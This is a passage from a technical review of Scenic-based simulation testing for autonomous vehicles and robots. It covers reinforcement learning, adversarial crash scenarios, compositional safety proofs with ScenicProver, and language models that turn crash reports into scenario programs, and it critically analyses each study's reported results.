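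### Scripted players as demonstrations

An agent that starts with random actions rarely scores, so it has few rewards to learn from. Azad and colleagues wrote simple Scenic policies for five attacking scenarios in which PPO struggled. In the scenario with only a goalkeeper to beat, the player runs toward the goal and shoots when it gets close to the goal or when the goalkeeper is within 7 meters.

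The researchers recorded 8,000 samples from each policy and trained a network to imitate them, then trained it further with 5 million steps of PPO. These agents did much better than agents trained with PPO alone in three of the five scenarios, and about as well in the other two. The demonstrations added less than 0.2% to the training data. But writing the policies required knowing roughly how to score, which is easier to put into a few lines for an open goal than for a full match.

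### Interfaces for driving and robots

Azad and colleagues connected Scenic to the training algorithm through OpenAI Gym, an interface that lets any algorithm train in any environment that supports it. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes Gym's successor. Scenic's *Supported Simulators* lists simulators for driving, aircraft and robots that could serve as environments in the same way. For robots, the robot's physical properties may need to vary as well as the scene. Fremont and colleagues have used Scenic to define distributions over properties such as mass, one of the values VerifAI varied when testing the pole-balancing network.

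In driving, Kai Xu's 2025 master's thesis at Berkeley introduced ScenicGym. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, made it faster by starting the simulator only once. The number of steps per second rose by 83% on a small map but only 6% on a large one. They used it to train an attacker that, as in *D4+*, tries to make the cars behind it crash, and compared this attacker with VerifAI's cross-entropy search:

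| Scenario | Method | Crashes found in 1,000 runs | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| single lane | cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| single lane | reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 |
| several lanes | cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |
| several lanes | reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 |

Chang, Vargas and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is more efficient with several lanes. It is more efficient per run, but cross-entropy found more crashes per minute (about 3.2, compared with 1.3 for reinforcement learning). A learned attacker can also find maneuvers that don't fit a template written in advance, because it chooses steering and throttle continuously.

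### Training on scenarios built to cause crashes

*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) uses adversarial scenarios to improve the car's driving. The system uses a language model to describe dangerous situations and assembles a Scenic program for each. It runs each program 50 times per route, narrows the parameter ranges toward values that caused collisions, and keeps the two worst runs.

The researchers further trained a driving network, already trained by reinforcement learning, separately for each of eight kinds of situation, such as a car running a red light. They used eight routes for training and two others for testing. They repeated this with four earlier scenario generators. The overall score combines safety, route completion and smooth driving.

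| Source of the training scenarios | Collision rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 55.9% | 0.632 |
| AdvSim | 21.6% | 0.806 |
| Learning-to-collide | 21.0% | 0.813 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 17.6% | 0.825 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 13.5% | 0.864 |
| ChatScene | 4.3% | 0.905 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gain over the best rival as 9%, which is a difference in percentage points. ChatScene's collision rate was about two thirds lower than that rival's.

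The test somewhat favored ChatScene because its scenes came from all five generators in roughly equal numbers, so about a fifth were ChatScene's own. If the network trained on the best competing generator's scenarios collided in about half of ChatScene's test scenes, and ChatScene's network collided in almost none, those scenes alone would explain the gap. ChatScene also supplied five different scenarios for each kind of situation, while the others supplied one, so its advantage may come from variety rather than from how dangerous its scenarios were.

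With longer training, the car learned to avoid collisions by stopping. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved the network at regular intervals and reported the version with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They appear to have chosen this version using the test scenes, which would make all the collision rates except the original network's too low. The 30% minimum is a weak safeguard against stopping, although ChatScene's high overall score suggests that its cars did not just stand still.

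Hostile scenarios can also affect driving systems they were not built for. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a test of LMDrive, which drives using a language model. Its driving score was 87.7 on ordinary routes, 83.7 with one hostile road user, and 80.4 when the surrounding traffic changed as well.

*Seeking to Collide* (2025) criticizes ChatScene and similar systems because their scenarios don't adapt during the simulation. This also matters in training, because ChatScene selects scenes in which the original network crashes, and these may become too easy as the network improves. *SceneStreamer* (2025) instead stores the path that the agent drove the last time it encountered a scenario and generates new traffic in response.

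### Adapting the difficulty to the learner

Domain randomization draws every training episode from one fixed distribution, often varying each value independently. Randomly sampling a Scenic program also draws from a fixed distribution, but the program can make values depend on each other, for example by always placing the defender near the ego. With either method, many episodes present situations that the agent has already mastered or cannot yet handle.

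Automatic environment design adjusts the distribution during training. Many of its methods favor scenarios with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible total reward and the agent's actual one. High regret means that a scenario is solvable but the agent does not solve it well yet. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, describe several ways to use it:

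- PAIRED trains a second network, the teacher, to propose high-regret scenarios.
- Prioritized level replay stores scenarios that the agent has already met and repeats those with high scores.
- ACCEL makes small random changes to high-regret scenarios and keeps the variants that also score highly.

*Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a Scenic program for crossing an intersection in CARLA. An optimizer chose the ego vehicle's route, the number and speed of the other cars, and whether those cars kept their distance and obeyed traffic lights. Some episodes used new values, and others replayed stored scenarios.

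Nobody knows the best possible reward for each scenario, so Brunnbauer and colleagues used the best that the agent had achieved there so far:

regret ≈ average over all steps of (best total reward so far − currently expected reward)

Suppose the agent once earned a reward of 50 on an empty road and now expects 30, while at a busy left turn it has never earned more than 5 and expects 4. The estimated room for improvement is 20 on the empty road and 1 at the left turn, so the optimizer favors the empty road, although the actual room for improvement may be far greater at the left turn. This may be why the optimizer moved toward straight routes and light traffic early in training. The agent's rewards rose faster than with domain randomization, but its scenarios were also easier.

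The fairer comparison used 12 scenarios kept out of training. All methods did about equally well on them at first, but performance later dropped more with domain randomization than with either the adaptive method or plain level replay. Brunnbauer and colleagues trained each method only three times, for 150,000 steps, so this is weak evidence.

Koprulu and colleagues ran a much larger test in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of recorded traffic situations at once. One of their scores for choosing what to replay is p(1 − p), where p is the share of cars that reach their destination. The score peaks at 0.25 when half the cars arrive and falls to about 0.05 when 95% do.

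With 1,000 training scenarios, level replay reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenarios a billion steps earlier than domain randomization and took 77% less time. With 80,000 scenarios, the best version needed 72% fewer steps, but simply favoring dense traffic worked equally well. The success rate includes cars that reach their destination after a collision, so it doesn't measure safety. Domain randomization also eventually reached 99%, and by some measures its cars drove more like people.

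Training on this scale would be difficult with the soccer interface. Running the soccer simulator through Scenic made it three times slower, partly because the interface rewrote a file before each episode. It ran at about 90 steps per second in a single process, so a billion steps would take more than four months. Simulators like GPUDrive process millions of actions per second.

A hand-written Scenic program has parameters and requirements, which GPUDrive's recordings lack. GPUDrive identifies each scenario only by a number, so Koprulu and colleagues could choose which recordings to replay but not modify them. They say that ACCEL would need a way to move cars or change their speeds while keeping the scene drivable, and PAIRED would need scenarios described by parameters. With Scenic, an engineer can also compare the training and test programs to see exactly how they differ.

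The engineer still has to decide what can vary. The optimizer for the intersection program could not add a cyclist because the program had no parameter for one.

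## Emergency braking: analyzing a system part by part

Most of the tests described so far ran a complete system through a whole scenario. This is slow, and any change to the system can make the earlier results obsolete. Researchers have found two ways to divide up the analysis of automatic emergency brakes. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) first work out when a mistake by the camera could cause a crash, then look for mistakes only in those situations. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) analyze each part of the system separately and combine the results into one probability.

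### A perfect detector and one that is always wrong

The car in the 2017 study uses radar for obstacles up to 30 meters away. Beyond that, a neural network decides whether the camera image shows a car, and if so, the braking system goes into a warning mode. In the test, a stationary car is up to 60 meters ahead and the ego starts at up to 40 miles per hour. The specification, written in temporal logic, requires the distance to stay above zero. The search has five steps:

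1. Replace the network with a perfect detector and find the starting speeds and distances that lead to a crash.
2. Do the same with a detector that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts for which the two outcomes differ.
4. Generate images of cars at those distances and find ones that the real network gets wrong.
5. Run the full system with those images and check whether it crashes.

The first two steps need no images, so they search only two dimensions, speed and distance. Their results divide the starts into three groups:

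| Perfect detector | Always-wrong detector | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| crash | crash | better detection alone can't prevent the crash |
| no crash | no crash | the detector seems not to matter |
| no crash | crash | the detector decides the outcome |

Fremont and colleagues also replaced a network's outputs with the true values when they tested the taxiing aircraft, but only after finding failures, to locate the fault. Here the replacement comes first and narrows the search for failures.

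The second group might not be safe. A detector that alternates between right and wrong answers could cause a crash that wouldn't happen if it were always right or always wrong, for example if the brake restarts a timer whenever the obstacle disappears. In a search, this only means missing some counterexamples. But Dreossi and colleagues suggest extending the method to prove safety, and a proof would have to rule out such cases.

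### Missed cars that cause a crash

Dreossi and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on pictures of a car on a desert road. The pictures varied in sideways position, distance and brightness, the same three features as in the earlier braking example. They built a simple map for each network from 1,000 sampled pictures to predict where the network will miss the car. On 300 new pictures, the maps' predictions differed from the networks' results 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. The maps are accurate enough to suggest pictures worth trying, and the last step uses the real network anyway.

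AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and recognize those in either lane. In dark pictures, these misses led to crashes:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Position of the car ahead | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | far right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | middle | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | far left | 12.41 |

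Moving the lead car to one side was enough to prevent the crash. The robustness value is the smallest distance during the run, so −24.60 means the ego car ended up 24.6 meters beyond the front of the obstacle. In this model the ego car can evidently drive straight through the obstacle, so a negative value proves a collision but is a poor measure of its severity.

Other candidates were harmless. Starting at 25 miles per hour and 45 meters from the car ahead, the ego vehicle stopped 7.67 meters short of it. If that start was in the third group, AlexNet must have recognized the car for part of the approach, because a detector that was always wrong would have caused a crash. Inception-v3 missed one car less than 5 meters away, but the mistake had no effect because the brake relies on radar at that distance.

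In a second case, a small network had to recognize cows on the road in a driving simulator. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues did not use the two artificial detectors here, and varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image. Most of the misclassified images they tried led to a collision.

The paper does not compare its method with a search of the whole system, so it is unclear how much time the method saves. The results also depend on how the pictures are matched to the simulation. For the desert road, someone set by hand the scale that converts distance in the picture to meters. If that scale is wrong, the network may have missed a car that looked farther away than intended.

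### A contract for each part

A counterexample shows that a brake can fail, but a regulator may want to know how often it does. ScenicProver, which extends Scenic, produces statements of the form "the car keeps its distance in at least 94% of cases".

The engineer first divides the system into components. Each has a fixed interface that lists its inputs from other components, its outputs to them, its sensor readings and its actions. A component can be implemented as readable code or as a black box such as a neural network.

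Each component then gets one or more contracts. A contract has two parts, an assumption and a guarantee, and a run satisfies it if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Both are temporal logic formulas that can contain any Scenic expression and compare values over time. For example, `always self.speed <= (next self.speed)` means that the car never slows down. (The paper says "never accelerates", which would require the opposite sign.)

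ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- Simulations of scenes from a Scenic program give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds.
- A proof gives a probability of 1. The engineer writes it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step.
- An assumption has whatever probability and confidence the engineer assigns to it, for example on the basis of a manufacturer's data sheet.

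Vin and colleagues apply this to a simplified car that follows another at up to 5.4 meters per second and must always stay more than 5 meters behind. The car estimates the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three estimates.

| Component | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| radar | error of at most 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | assumption |
| laser | error of at most 0.1 m without rain or snow | assumption |
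| median filter | returns the middle of the three values | proof |
| speedometer | shows the true speed | assumption |
| throttle filter | brakes fully if the estimated distance is too small | proof |
| brakes | full braking lowers the speed by 0.9 m/s per time step, or to zero | assumption, at least 99% |

If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 meters of the truth, so is the median, whatever the camera's estimate. The contracts therefore prove that perception is accurate when the weather is dry and the car ahead is wide. About 35% of the scenes meet both conditions, so only the other 65% need simulations.

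A final Lean proof connects the parts by showing that if the estimate is accurate, the throttle filter commands full braking in time, and if the brakes then work as stated, the car stays more than 5 meters away. A person had to write this proof because it involves products of variables, for which no general automatic method exists. A separate tool, Pacti, handles the simpler combinations automatically.

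### From the parts to one probability

Suppose one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂. Both then hold together with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is true even if the two never fail in the same run. The confidence levels multiply if the evidence for each contract is independent.

In eight hours, ScenicProver completed 3,643 valid simulations in the conditions not covered by the proof, and perception stayed accurate in 3,446 of them. It also sampled 1,876 scenes that the proof did cover and counted them as successes without simulating them. That makes 5,322 successes out of 5,519, or 96.43%. The lower bound for perception is 95.59% at 99.9% confidence. Combined with the 99% for the brakes, this gives

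0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459

The car therefore keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, at a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%. For comparison, Vin and colleagues spent the same time on simulations in all conditions:

| Time spent testing | Bound without the sensor guarantees | Bound with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27.87% | 49.12% |
| 15 minutes | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 1 hour | 90.49% | 93.10% |
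| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Fifteen minutes of testing with the guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them. The assumption about the brakes limited both bounds to at most 99%, however long the testing ran.

### Where the extra three points come from

If the sensor guarantees are true, skipping scenes should not change the success rate much, because the skipped scenes would have passed in simulation too. But in the comparison run, perception was accurate in 3,374 of 3,594 valid simulations (93.88%), which leaves 220 failures. At the other run's failure rate, there would have been about 128, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

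One possible explanation is that perception sometimes failed even in dry weather behind a wide car. The guarantees would then be false in the simulator, and the bound of 94.59% would have no basis. Another possible explanation is that the two runs tested different mixtures of scenes. With equal success rates, the comparison run would have reached a bound of about 94.4%, so skipping the proved scenes would have raised the bound by only about 0.2 points.

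Vin and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of the whole system, but its simulations checked only whether the distance estimate stayed within 0.1 meters of the truth. The final bound also depended on the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes. A direct test would check whether the car stays 5 meters away. It would probably give a much higher bound, since a momentary error of 11 centimeters rarely brings a car too close. If the car had kept its distance in all 3,594 runs, the bound would have been 99.8%.

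The second case, a drone that must stay more than a meter from a wall and the floor, is a fairer comparison because the whole-system test checked this distance directly. In eight hours of that test, the drone passed all 1,752 simulations, which put its success rate at 99.61% or higher with 99.9% confidence. With guarantees for the drone's position sensors and its response to commands in limited wind, ScenicProver needed to simulate only 1,738 of 3,718 scenes. The drone passed all of those, and the bound rose to 99.81%, which halved the largest failure rate consistent with the evidence.

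All these bounds apply only to the simulated system, as Vin and colleagues acknowledge. The braking case also contains no neural network. Its "camera" takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a small random error, although ScenicProver can work with realistic sensors. The 2017 study did run real image classifiers.

The bounds also depend on how often the Scenic program produces each kind of weather and car. If a proof covers a share s of the scenes and the contract holds in at least a fraction p of the rest, the total is at least

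s + (1 − s)p

For the braking car, s is about 0.34 and p is 0.9334, which again gives about 95.6% for perception. In a rainy region where the proof covers only a tenth of the scenes, the same p would give 94.0%, and the final bound would fall to 93.0%. The real p might be lower too, since more of the remaining scenes would have rain.

Dividing the system also saves work when a part changes. If the manufacturer replaces the camera, the proofs about the throttle filter and the median remain valid, and only perception needs new simulations.

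### Dividing the scenario instead of the system

Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, divide the drive into stages instead of dividing the system into parts. In their main example, one car follows another along a straight road to an intersection, where the lead car turns left, turns right or goes straight. They simulate the straight road first and save both cars' final positions and headings. The intersection simulations start from these saved states, so one set of straight-road runs can be used for all three directions.

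The specification must be Markovian, which means that a computer can check it at each moment without knowing what happened before. "Stay 5 to 15 meters behind the leader" qualifies. The follower satisfied this rule in every run on the straight road and in 91%, 90% and 88% of runs in the three continuations, which are equally likely. The estimate for the whole drive is

1.00 × (0.91 + 0.90 + 0.88) / 3 ≈ 0.90

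Simulating the whole drive gave an estimate of 0.88 and took 3.85 times as many simulation steps. But the estimate from stages is less precise because it includes, for example, only 50 runs of the right turn. For equal precision, whole drives would need only about 1.5 times as many steps.

In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to rules that need memory, such as "never drive below a set speed for more than three steps in a row". They simulate each kind of road separately and give more weight to runs whose starting states resemble the end of the previous stage. The estimate can be far off when few runs have such starting states. In the worst of 28 cases, the estimate was 43%, compared with 31% from simulating the whole drive.

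With the same total computing time for each drive, the two methods were about equally accurate. The advantage of testing in stages is that the same simulations of a curve or an intersection can be reused for every drive that contains one, while testing whole drives requires running new simulations for each new combination.

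## Scenario programs written by language models from crash reports

People who know Scenic well wrote most of the scenario programs described so far. Anyone else has to learn Scenic's specifiers, behaviors and map library before running a first test. Crash reports would supply plenty of material for such programs, but turning the reports into simulations by hand is slow. For one study, Waymo paid trained experts to reconstruct each of 72 crashes in Arizona.

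Language models can write code from plain English, but they learn a programming language from examples, and Scenic has few. *ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) reports fewer than 30 public Scenic programs. By comparison, OpenAI trained Codex, an early code-writing model, on 159 gigabytes of Python.

### One report, from text to program

According to *Txt2Sce* (2025), the California collision reports behind the near-accident programs in ScenicRules have five sections each. The last describes in ordinary prose what the vehicles did before the crash. Elmaaroufi and colleagues collected more than 500 of these reports from five years and sorted them by difficulty. They rated a report easy if only one road user moved, and hard if three or more moved or someone drove aggressively.

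One of the reports concerns a collision between a cyclist and a paused Cruise self-driving car at Clay and Kearny Streets. The ScenicNL system turns such a report into a program through a chain of prompts:

1. The language model plays three crash experts, who each list the relevant objects and then agree on a final list. Here one expert included the car's rear fender and another the intersection, but the final list had only the car and the cyclist.
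2. The model describes how the objects are placed, which of them move, and in what order things happen.
3. It lists what the report leaves out, in this case the weather, the time of day, the layout of the intersection, and what the car and the cyclist did beforehand.
4. The three experts propose a probability distribution for each missing value.
5. The model replaces each proposal with the closest distribution that Scenic supports. It also picks the closest match from CARLA's maps and vehicles and from Scenic's ready-made behaviors.
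6. It writes the constants, behaviors and positions as separate pieces of code. The Scenic compiler checks each piece, and the model corrects any errors it reports.
7. The model writes the full program, with three similar programs as examples. The compiler checks it, CARLA runs it, and the model again receives any error messages.

The early steps use English because the model's training data covers traffic far more than it covers Scenic. The later steps use constrained decoding, which blocks some invalid output as the model generates it, such as a weather setting that CARLA doesn't have.

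The compiler is good at catching small mistakes. In one program, the language model left out the quotation marks around a truck's model name. The compiler reported an undefined name, and the language model added the quotation marks.

### Guessing the missing numbers

The model wrote the cyclist's speed as `Normal(10, 1)`, a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. It used truncated normal distributions for two other values. One, presumably the distance at which the cyclist starts to brake, averages 5 meters and always lies between 4 and 6. The other is how hard the cyclist brakes, from 90% to 100% of full force.

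Scenic measures speed in meters per second, so this cyclist rides at about 36 kilometers per hour, which is fast for a city street. The model may have written the speed in miles per hour, and 10 miles per hour is only 4.5 meters per second. The difference could determine whether there is a crash. If the bicycle can brake at 5 meters per second squared, it needs 10 meters to stop from the higher speed and would hit the car in nearly every run. From the lower speed it needs 2 meters and would always stop in time. The program may therefore reproduce the collision only because of an implausible speed, which a compiler would not detect.

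The distributions are the language model's guesses and are not based on traffic data, so a failure rate measured with them would not apply to real roads. Unlike an exact reconstruction, the program lets an engineer change one line to find out what would have happened with a slower cyclist.

### What the 90% success rate covers

Elmaaroufi and colleagues compared ScenicNL with simpler ways of prompting, using 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant. People familiar with Scenic rated from 1 to 5 how accurately each program reflected its report.

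| Method | Programs that compile | Accuracy | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| description of Scenic only | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| the same, with fixed example programs | 11% | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| the same, with examples similar to the report | 1% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| constrained decoding | 26% | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| ScenicNL | 90% | 4.1 | 109.9 |

ScenicNL's advantage over the simpler methods is mostly that more of its programs compile. Choosing examples similar to the crash report gave almost the same accuracy, but hardly any of those programs compiled. The simpler methods received no compiler feedback, so the table doesn't show how much the debates between imaginary experts contributed.

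A later comparison suggests that the long chain is not essential. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study by Xu of 100 cases from a US crash database. A prompt with reasoning steps and examples produced code that compiled in 90% of cases, compared with about 80% for ScenicNL and 9% for a prompt without examples. For ScenicRules, Chang and colleagues also used a simple prompt with examples and had a person make the remaining corrections.

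The accuracy ratings for ScenicNL cover only easy reports. In a typical easy report, another driver hits a legally stopped self-driving car from behind. Such crashes are common. *Txt2Sce* started with 387 California reports and had only 180 left after removing rear-end collisions. But a program that reproduces one hardly tests the ego, because the ego has little to decide. On hard reports, ScenicNL had trouble with maneuvers such as overtaking, for which Scenic had no ready-made behavior.

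### Programs that run but show the wrong thing

A program compiles if Scenic accepts the code, and it runs if the simulator can execute it. Neither means that the program depicts the crash described in the report. Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that a file containing only comments would compile.

They measured all three for 13 models, using 30 short descriptions of traffic situations instead of crash reports. Four models were commercial, and nine were open code-writing models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama families, which can run on a local computer. The table shows six of the models, each with its best prompting method. All six prompts included the three stored programs whose descriptions were most similar to the new one.

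| Model | Compiles | Produces a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% |

The smallest model in the table, with 1.5 billion parameters, has the best results in both columns, but its simulations often left out key elements of the description or added things that weren't in it. The few simulations that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced were good, though most were of simple static scenes.

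Eleven researchers with automotive experience rated simulations from five language models against reference simulations. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, with 52.8 out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B scored about 46, or 88% of GPT-4o's score. If failed programs received the lowest rating, GPT-4o's 20 working simulations averaged about 79 and the Qwen model's 23 averaged about 61. The open Qwen model thus partly made up for lower quality by producing more working simulations.

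Checking whether a program matches a crash report is hard because two good programs for the same report can differ in almost every line. Each program can also produce many different runs, so a video of one run can look right while others go wrong. For example, if a program starts a car 5 to 50 meters behind a cyclist, the crash may happen only in runs where the car starts close to the cyclist.

Comparing the text of a program with a reference is cheaper than asking experts. One such measure, edit similarity, is

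1 − (single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer program)

Average edit similarity correlated at 0.85 with the experts' scores across the five models, though five is a very small sample. Across individual programs, the correlation was only 0.26, and the best text measure reached 0.34. These measures may help narrow down a list of models, but an engineer can't rely on them to judge whether a particular program matches its description.

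Replacing three fixed examples with three retrieved for their similarity raised the share of GPT-4o's programs that compiled from 37% to 67%. The test may overstate this benefit. Bauerfeind and colleagues kept the test programs themselves out of the retrieval database, but very similar programs may have remained in it. Of the 146 programs in the collection, 40 came from ChatScene, which wrote five for each kind of situation, and 29 came from a single template. A new crash report will often have no such close match.

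### Filling in a form

Language models can also write something other than Scenic. *LeGEND* (2024) describes an early system in which one model lists the events of an accident in order, a second turns the list into a formal scenario, and a search then looks for dangerous versions of that scenario. Rong and colleagues have GPT-5 write constraints for a solver.

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (February 2026) uses the small model GPT-4o mini to fill in a form from reports in a US crash research database. The reports include a written summary and a sketch of the scene, which can show positions that the summary leaves out.

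The form has fields for the weather and time, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rule that someone broke. It describes positions relative to other vehicles, such as "in front of the ego, coming from the left", so the model does not have to invent coordinates. In response to a second prompt, the model checks every field against the report and corrects any errors. Ordinary software then inserts the answers into a Scenic template for a straight road, a curve, an intersection or a T-junction. The templates leave quantities such as speed, position and timing open, so one report can produce thousands of variations.

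The researchers compared the completed forms with ones prepared by people. The model was right about the environment and the road in 100% of cases, vehicle movements in 98%, and the broken rule in 97%. These are the best fidelity figures in any of the studies, but they measure how well the model understood the report, not whether the simulation shows the same crash. A template can also lose information, for example by setting every daytime crash at noon.

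The form also limits which crashes the system can represent. Its published definition allows only cars and trucks, so it could not include the cyclist at Clay and Kearny Streets. ScenicNL has no such restriction, but its model can make mistakes in many more places.

### Writing the program piece by piece

*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write code but gives it one small task at a time. The model first sets the map and weather, then writes the road layout, the ego, each of the other objects and the conditions for ending the run. For each piece, the system gives the model all the code written so far, which helps the pieces fit together, and retrieves three similar snippets from existing Scenic programs. Before the system writes any code, users can correct its interpretation of their description in a chat.

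The test set has 123 descriptions: 52 from United Nations vehicle regulations, 47 from US crash and pre-crash data, and 24 from a CARLA driving competition. The main measure is called the "compilation success rate", but it counts programs that run in the simulator. It is therefore stricter than ScenicNL's 90%, which counts programs that compile. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rate depended heavily on what the prompts contained:

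| Contents of the prompts | Programs that run |
|---|---|
| task only | 0% |
| plus rules of Scenic | 12% |
| plus fixed examples | 47% |
| plus reasoning steps | 54% |
| plus retrieved code snippets | 76% |
| plus retrieved documentation | 57% |

Adding documentation pages made the results worse, perhaps because the pages explain concepts and offer few patterns to copy. Gao and colleagues chose the best of 12 versions on the same 123 descriptions used for the final comparison, so 76% may be slightly too high. They leave feedback from the simulator to future work. Since error messages helped ScenicNL, adding them here would be an obvious next step.

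With the same model and descriptions, 30% of ChatScene's programs ran, compared with 16% for the retrieval method from *David vs. Goliath*. The retrieval method had done far better in its own test. The drop is consistent with the suspicion that programs closely resembling the test programs helped it there, although the new descriptions may also be harder.

To check fidelity, a human evaluator scored each working program separately for the road, traffic lights and signs, temporary changes such as construction zones, objects, and weather and time of day. Gao and colleagues average these scores to 76% and multiply by the share of programs that run:

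0.764 × 0.761 ≈ 0.58

The overall accuracy is 58%. The environment scored 96% and the road 91%, but objects, which include the moving vehicles and pedestrians and matter most in a crash, scored only 58%. Using the object score alone, the overall figure would be about 44%.

Gao and colleagues also tested 13 models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%, less than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the prompts' fixed reasoning steps interfered with the larger model's own reasoning. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and four Qwen models served over the internet scored at most 15%. Five open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS and Gemma 3, scored below 2%.

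Qwen2.5-Coder 14B produced simulations for 77% of the descriptions in *David vs. Goliath*, so these low rates don't prove that small models can't write Scenic. In that study, the models could adapt whole programs, while Chat2Scenic requires them to follow long instructions through many steps. Both studies show that success rates depend on the combination of model, prompt and test set.

Much stronger models have appeared since these tests. They will probably make fewer coding errors and may need simpler prompts, but they still won't have facts that a report leaves out, such as the cyclist's speed.

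### Failures in driving systems

A program that faithfully reproduces a crash provides only the input for a test. In ScenicNL's programs, a scripted behavior drives the ego vehicle. To test a driving system, an engineer has to replace that script with the system's software, which may brake earlier than the car in the report and never reach the dangerous moment. Elmaaroufi and colleagues leave testing with tools such as VerifAI to later work. The other two studies in which models write Scenic directly, one by Bauerfeind and colleagues and one by Gao and colleagues, also evaluate the programs rather than a driving system.

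The form-based pipeline went further by connecting its programs to Autoware in CARLA. A monitor checked each run against 11 California traffic rules, including those on stopping, speed and following distance. According to the paper, 2,000 variations consistently reproduced the intended violations, such as crossing into the opposite lane or running a red light.

Such a violation is a failure of Autoware only if the car Autoware controls committed it. If a scripted driver runs the red light as described in the crash report, the program is working as intended, and Autoware's response still has to be tested.

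ScenicRules and ChatScene exposed failures in the driving agents they tested. But after the language model had produced its text, both searched for parameter values that cause failures, so the text alone does not account for the results.
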